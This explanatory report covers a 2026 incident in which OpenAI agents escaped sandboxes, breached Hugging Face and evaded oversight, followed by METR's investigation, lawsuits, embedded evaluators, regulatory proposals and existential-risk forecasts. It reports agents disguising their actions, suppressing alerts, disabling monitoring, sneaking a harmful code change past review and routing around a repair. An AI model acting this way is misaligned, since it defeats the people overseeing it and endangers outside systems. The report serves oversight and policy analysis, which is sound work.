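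The team led by METR had much less freedom. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message system's beginnings in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's response to the warnings was also out of scope. A crash investigator would probably have wanted to examine all three.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Unlike the transportation board, which doesn't need airlines to invite it back, METR faces the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. It acknowledges that it took this risk into account in some editorial decisions, but it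 stands by its findings.

Even so, the investigation produced far more detail than OpenAI was required to provide, and OpenAI supplied fuller records after the investigators pointed out gaps. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A government could give such investigators legal powers, so AI's lack of an independent board makes it different from aviation only in degree.

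Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a safety warning that one airline gave its own pilots but that did not reach a crew at another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge after misunderstanding a similar instruction, and United had warned only its own pilots.

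The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send their reports to the space agency NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

An equivalent for AI could have helped the employees who noticed the agents' behaviour in May. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents even when it is unsure how significant they are. But the company still decides what to disclose, and companies' disclosures have often come weeks or months late. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that some came only after independent researchers had found the incidents.

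### AI agents reading the evidence

METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average record had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it. Reading all the records would take 130,000 hours, or about 22 years of full-time work for three people.

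The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One missed a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. A second analyst then suggested that the first analyst's assessment might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

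METR found no sign that its AI analysts lied, but it can't rule this out. One investigator wrote on the social network X, in posts that The Code reproduces, that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysts. The investigator also expects such investigations to get harder.

Accident investigators usually rely on instruments that don't share the fault under investigation. Metal fatigue in the Comet's fuselage, for example, didn't affect the microscopes that metallurgists used to examine it. But police officers who investigate other officers may be too sympathetic to their colleagues. Copies of one AI model investigating each other might be worse, because they could all overlook the same deception.

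Investigators can reduce this problem with more effort. They could use models from several developers, read a random sample of the records themselves, or add invented examples of deception to the records and count how many the AI analysts find. If the analysts found 90 out of 100, investigators could estimate that they miss about a tenth of such examples, though real deception might be harder to spot. For now, investigations that rely on AI analysts differ from older ones in degree. They would differ in kind if only AI systems could understand the evidence and nobody could check those systems independently.

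In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and it found no case of an agent erasing its earlier record. Still, an AI agent might alter its logs, whereas a faulty aircraft doesn't alter its flight recorder, so AI investigators need the tamper-proof logs that insider security already uses.

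### Pauses and lawsuits

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

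The companies chose these pauses themselves and set the conditions for ending them. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, the American regulator kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software. A regulator could have the same power over an AI model, although stopping its use would be harder if people outside the company already had copies.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of them all. That is more than OpenAI had made public, according to KPBS's *California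 sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure could cover anything from brief lapses to serious attacks, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the incidents were.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay for its alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but rejected California's description of the company. He said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, and he defended releasing AI gradually, arguing that some risks appear only in real use.

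Two days after the California suit, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents suspected of entering banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). She has not decided whether to bring charges. Criminal investigations could make employees less willing to report mistakes, which is one reason aviation separates safety reporting from punishment.

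### Ordinary accidents or something new

California and OpenAI disagree about why the attack happened, but both accounts fit older theories of accidents. California calls it "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, an explanation in line with high reliability theory. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, which sounds like what Perrow called a normal accident. Each side also has an interest in its own account, because California's case is stronger if OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and weaker if nobody could have.

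The missed warnings support California's account, since OpenAI knew before July that agents could get out of their sandboxes. Perrow's theory explains other details better. The agents got out through an internal service that was partly a safety measure, since it supplied them with software so that they wouldn't need to fetch it from the internet. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems, so ordinary precautions can make a large difference.

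Neither theory was designed for a hazard that searches for a way out. In Perrow's accidents, several failures coincide by chance. Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible exits and engineers have closed each one with 99.9 per cent reliability. Something that hits one exit at random has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it open, while agents that try every exit and share what they learn have a 63 per cent chance of getting out (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

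Computer security engineers already design for people who search like this. OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though they do require stricter defences. On this reading, the 2026 incidents were part industrial accident and part burglary, so developers need precautions against both.

The case for a new kind of vigilance rests on AI agents' interference with human monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island misled operators only because of a badly designed light, and engineers could fix the light knowing that the valve would not adapt to the repair. AI agents, however, may find ways around a repair. After OpenAI rebuilt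 its internal service in July, agents were on the internet again within three days and had a new way to exchange messages.

That one repair was made in a hurry by people who didn't yet understand what the agents were doing, so its failure doesn't show that a better one would fail. Perrow's theory suggests making the system simpler and more loosely coupled instead of adding another alarm. OpenAI could test fewer agents at a time, on machines that share no software service or passwords, and have a person check each batch before the next one starts. The tests would take longer and cost more.

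## Inspectors, auditors and standards bodies

Testing AI agents in small, separate batches takes time and money, and in 2026 AI companies mostly decided for themselves whether to do it. In older industries, outsiders have a say in such decisions. A government can post inspectors inside a company, rival companies can inspect one another, or an international body can check how well each government supervises its own companies.

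### An inspector with an office in the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at power stations in 1978 and extended the programme to every plant after the Three Mile Island accident. Most plants have at least two. The inspectors work in an office that the plant's owner must provide, and they watch tests, read logs and attend meetings. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Nobody may announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks.

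Employees at a nuclear plant can speak to inspectors in private, and the law forbids the plant's owner to punish them for it. The NRC publishes its inspection reports, and it can fine the owner or order a reactor to shut down. Inspectors have to leave a plant after a few years so they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

Resident inspectors still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only about a centimetre of cladding to hold back the pressurised water. NRC staff had been worried about cracks in such lids and had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of 2001. Although the agency had the access and legal power it needed, it let the owner keep running the plant until February.

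### Rivals who inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, because an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them. INPO staff review each plant about every two years, together with engineers borrowed from other companies. INPO grades the plant and tells the heads of the other companies the result, which embarrasses the companies that do badly. A poor grade can also raise the owner's insurance premium. INPO keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will speak frankly.

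American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output around 1980 and have averaged about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a policy professor who sits on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, credits the institute with improving both safety and economic performance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the institute caused.

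INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Peer review seems to have worked there partly because a regulator had already closed the plant.

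### Grading governments instead of companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets rules for airlines, the International Maritime Organization sets them for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works against money laundering. Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, explains in *Foreign Affairs* that these bodies assess whether governments regulate companies properly. They do not inspect companies themselves, and they leave enforcement to national regulators, other states and markets.

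The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF puts countries with weak laws or regulators on a grey list or a black list. Banks elsewhere must check transactions with blacklisted countries more carefully. A mistake can bring a fine of billions of dollars, so many banks stop doing business there. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

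Aviation has a similar penalty. In 2021 the US regulator concluded that its Mexican counterpart no longer met international standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until Mexico corrected the problems in 2023.

But checks on countries can miss wrongdoing at a single company. Between 2007 and 2015 about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. Neither country was on the FATF's lists. This would be a more serious weakness in AI, where one company might be able to cause a catastrophe on its own.

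### How evaluators got inside AI companies

Outsiders used to see AI models mainly just before release. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies also let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies periodically, whether or not they were releasing a model. It could disclose confidential information only with the companies' approval.

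In September 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its models, records and staff. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would too. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

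Anthropic acted first, and by 15 October it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators posting inspectors in large banks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says evaluators may not own Anthropic shares or take its funding. Other groups get less access, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish.

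OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. The four have different tasks:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against the company.
- METR examines OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far and chooses what to look for. The two also plan for METR to test OpenAI's monitors.
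- Transluce checks whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).
- Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

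### What the evaluators may see and say

The table compares a resident inspector's position with METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. The main sources for Apollo's terms are Mowshowitz and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or models | The whole plant, at any time | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Agreed models, including versions saved during training |
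| Records | Whatever the inspection requires | Most internal information, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Relevant code, data and training records; OpenAI may withhold some for security, commercial or technical reasons |
| Staff | Anyone, in private | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
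| Duration | Permanent post, held by a succession of inspectors | In place since October 2026 | Four months |
| Publication | The NRC decides | METR decides; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Who chose the inspector | The government | The company | The company |

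Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so.

Several safety researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff message one another. An outsider who read those messages might have noticed the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach.

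Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, argues that embedded auditing only works if auditors have real employee-level access and aren't just doing a job the company hired them for. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but the NRC's rule on access already offers a definition OpenAI could adapt.

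Anthropic's arrangement is closer to a resident inspector's, but it is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Even a large team may not be enough. According to press reports in 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion.

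Both companies also chose their own evaluators. Financial auditing shows why that matters. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Companies still choose their auditors, but in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditing firms and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit.

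### Proposals for stronger oversight

Victor wants AI companies to set up their own version of INPO. A few American companies could start it, since they control most of the frontier market. He thinks Amodei's evaluators would do a similar job but lack the independence they need. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also recommends the nuclear model, because AI companies are "hostages of one another", as reactor owners were.

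Victor himself says the comparison is imperfect, because companies regulate themselves partly out of fear that the government will otherwise do it more harshly, and he thinks the US government can no longer make that threat credible. Reactor owners also rarely competed for the same customers in 1979, because most were local monopolies. AI companies that lent engineers to inspect one another would expose secrets worth billions to their rivals.

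The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the AI industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that most American stockbrokers must join. The Authority can fine or expel members, and a government agency oversees it, so a similar body for AI would give peer review some legal force.

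In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball proposes that private organisations verify developers' safety claims. He opposes a licensing agency like the one for medicines because AI's risks are too varied for a single body, and because the industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on it. His objection to a single agency is reasonable, but private verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to be lenient.

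Trager proposes an international standards body modelled on the FATF. Its standards could forbid developers to deploy models that pose serious biological risks, and require outside monitoring and safety evaluations. They could also require people to closely supervise any AI system that develops its successor, and to be able to stop it. The body would certify countries whose laws met the standards. Members could refuse to buy AI services from other countries or to sell them chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months because it would need no treaty or foreign inspectors.

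The plan's main attraction is speed, and Trager points out that the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist finance within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But laws are a poor guide to what regulators do, and since 2013 the FATF has also assessed how well its members' rules work in practice. It has trouble disciplining its strongest member. In 2016 it found that the United States did far too little to make companies reveal their real owners, yet it never put the country on a list. An AI body would face this problem from the start, because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers. Other members would have some leverage over both, since the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

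PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a related plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would join the European Union in allowing only AI products that had passed safety tests and independent audits into their markets. Together, those markets might be too large for developers to give up.

Others would build on existing treaties. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have already managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose work is a useful precedent. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and in 2023 it confirmed that member states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had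 declared. But inspections didn't stop Syria's government, which was willing to lie, from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

Any of these bodies would need rules that an inspector can check. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, if a rule forbids companies to connect agents to the internet during a cyber test, an inspector can examine the cables and network records. A rule that a model must have no hidden goals would be much harder to enforce, because nobody can yet reliably check whether a model has them.

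### Powers that governments already have

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, have independent experts evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that don't comply. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

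The Act's reporting duty also has a gap. A company might not have to report an incident that does no physical damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission has tried to narrow the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model as reportable.

California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send state officials summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. A loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a law on AI audits.

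Reporting rules that cover only damage miss incidents that could teach lessons with little or no harm. August (2026), an AI auditor, describes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault without making a formal report, and no rule required one. She wants governments to make companies register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a legal deadline. She also wants independent auditors to examine the environments in which companies test their models.

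The US government can already force AI models offline, as it did in June 2026, when an order took down two of Anthropic's models worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Rasser proposes a review agency with powers set out in law, so that officials have options short of a shutdown.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also asks for a national framework, which would build on the state laws and strengthen CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans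 would have to join them. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection might win that much support.

### Starting before there is a product

Some evaluators mentioned in Infobae's article argue that a review at the end of development comes too late, because a model may behave dangerously during training or when the company's own staff use it. The incidents of 2026 support this argument, since many happened during tests or internal work.

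Other regulators also start early. NRC inspectors examine welds and concrete while a reactor is under construction, and a drug company needs permission before it first tests a new medicine on people. A law could require an AI developer to register a large training run in advance and admit inspectors from the first day. It could also require a review before employees connect a new model to the company's systems. Existing laws mostly don't go that far, but nothing about AI prevents legislators from extending them, and the main public expense would be the inspectors' salaries.

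### Experts who work for the companies

An inspector has to know what to look for. Nuclear regulators and INPO could recruit from the US Navy, which had trained thousands of people to run reactors on its ships. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. AI has no comparable source of experts. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that train them, and the companies keep many of their methods secret.

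Regulators who lack experts tend to rely on those of the companies they regulate. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it didn't fully understand the flight-control software behind the two crashes. Victor warns that a review by people who don't know what they are looking for can be worse than no review. He doubts AI companies would lend one another their best staff, but he believes enough top engineers are worried about AI to staff a peer-review body if it paid well.

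Money would help a lot here. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million a year each would cost $200 million, 4% of what OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire. AI companies could cover this through fees, as reactor owners do for most of the NRC's budget. Legislators would have to exempt the inspectors from ordinary government pay scales, set penalties for leaking trade secrets, and decide how soon inspectors could work for a company they had inspected.

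These measures would take a few years to produce a competent inspectorate, and its knowledge would go out of date unless inspectors kept moving between research and government. They also wouldn't solve the scientific problem of testing a model that can detect when it is being tested, though a good inspector could tell the public that the company hadn't solved it either.

### Models that change within months

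A reactor stays much the same for decades, and its owner needs the NRC's approval before making a change that significantly affects safety. AI companies replace their models within months, so an inspector's findings about one model may not apply to the next.

Suppose it takes four months to review a model, and a company finishes a new one every two months. A single team of reviewers would fall further behind with each model. A second team would let them keep up, but the company would still finish two newer models by the time each report arrived. More money wouldn't shorten that delay unless larger teams also worked faster. A law could forbid the company to use a new model until the review was complete, but the company would then lose months to any competitor in a country without such a law. This is a strong argument for the trade restrictions that Trager proposes.

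Inspectors can also focus on things that change more slowly, such as how the company investigates alarms, who can stop a training run and whether managers act on warnings. INPO reviews a plant's management as well as its equipment, and METR has begun to do something similar by assessing whole companies. An inspector who did this could have questioned OpenAI's quick return to cyber testing in July, whichever model the agents were using.

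Inspection will get harder if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats this automation as the most likely reason AI development would outpace any fixed schedule of reviews. The proposal would require developers to report every quarter on how much of their research they have automated and how people oversee it, and to report important changes within four business days. Regulators would then know when they were falling behind, but they would still need the power to make a company wait.

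## Surveys and forecasts that rank AI against other perils

An AI regulator's decisions about how many inspectors to hire and how long to make a company wait should depend partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Governments face the same choice over nuclear war and pandemics, with limited money for all three. Estimates for different perils are hard to compare because they usually come from different people using different definitions, but a few researchers have tried to use one method for several perils.

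### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. The other 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields related to existential risk. Participants made forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for good arguments.

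The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave an estimate and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that people who score well this way also forecast the near future well. It is unclear whether they forecast the distant future well.

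The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in a separate survey, without discussion, because written arguments might have helped someone planning an attack. The table combines Hadshar's figures with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* All the figures are median estimates of the probability by 2100.

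| Peril | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Experts who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 29 or 30 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 13 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 7 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of extinction from all causes combined. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction.

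Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and would probably spare people on isolated Pacific islands. A hostile AI system might go after the survivors, although some participants doubted it would find this worth the effort.

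The expert columns don't show how any one group ranked the perils, because AI experts judged AI and nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons. People may also choose a field because its dangers already worry them. The experts weren't typical of their professions either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on such risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

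Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so differences in their AI estimates partly reflect how much they worry in general. The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute got estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers hadn't tested this.

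The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' views closer together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. One participant described spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had been forgotten.

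### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. These figures are one author's judgement, and they are higher than estimates of extinction alone would be because they include any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

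Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise. "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude," he wrote, as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. James Fodor disputes even the order of magnitude. He challenged Ord's figures for AI and pandemics in *Critical review of The Precipice*, and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005 per cent, or 1 in 200,000.

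Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, but they disagree about what comes second. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, while the superforecasters think nuclear weapons are about seven times as likely to do so as engineered pathogens.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), written four years after the book, Ord said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in AI and pandemic risk were mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of the changes was large enough to alter them. He considered climate risk lower partly because countries had made the world safer by doing enough to avoid the worst path for emissions. Scientists had also found that a given amount of carbon dioxide was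 less likely to cause extreme warming than they had feared, which meant the danger had always been smaller than it seemed.

Ord's assessment of AI has held up less well. He took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents, unlike earlier game-playing systems, though he expected that people could turn them into agents. Developers have since done so on a large scale. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total risk this century at roughly one in six.

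### How accurate the forecasters have been

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

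| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The scores AI reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The scores on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
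| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasters also made mistakes in the other direction. They expected machines to be removing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters did better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how dangerous they thought AI, nuclear war or pathogens were. The results therefore don't show which group to believe about 2100. The organisers had expected this difficulty. Their 2022 proposal, *Improving judgments of existential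 risk*, explained that feedback on questions about existential risk comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predict other people's forecasts, don't show whether superforecasters or experts are right about AI risk either. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.088 per cent. But superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts with one another.

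The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which gives them a reason to raise their estimates of the danger, and a survey after the tournament suggests by how much. The institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The ratio between the two groups' estimates therefore fell from about nine to six. So most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and the speed of recent progress is weak evidence about that.

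### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

A government may not need to know which group is right before it acts. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of emergency doctors, who investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is worse than a false alarm. He contrasts them with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

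His main example of ignoring the rule is the space shuttle Challenger. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the rubber O-ring seals could fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but its managers gave way after NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

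NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 shuttle launches. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the risk at about one in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about one in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39 per cent if the engineers' figure had been.

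Price thinks AI should be held to a much stricter standard than a shuttle, and he suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

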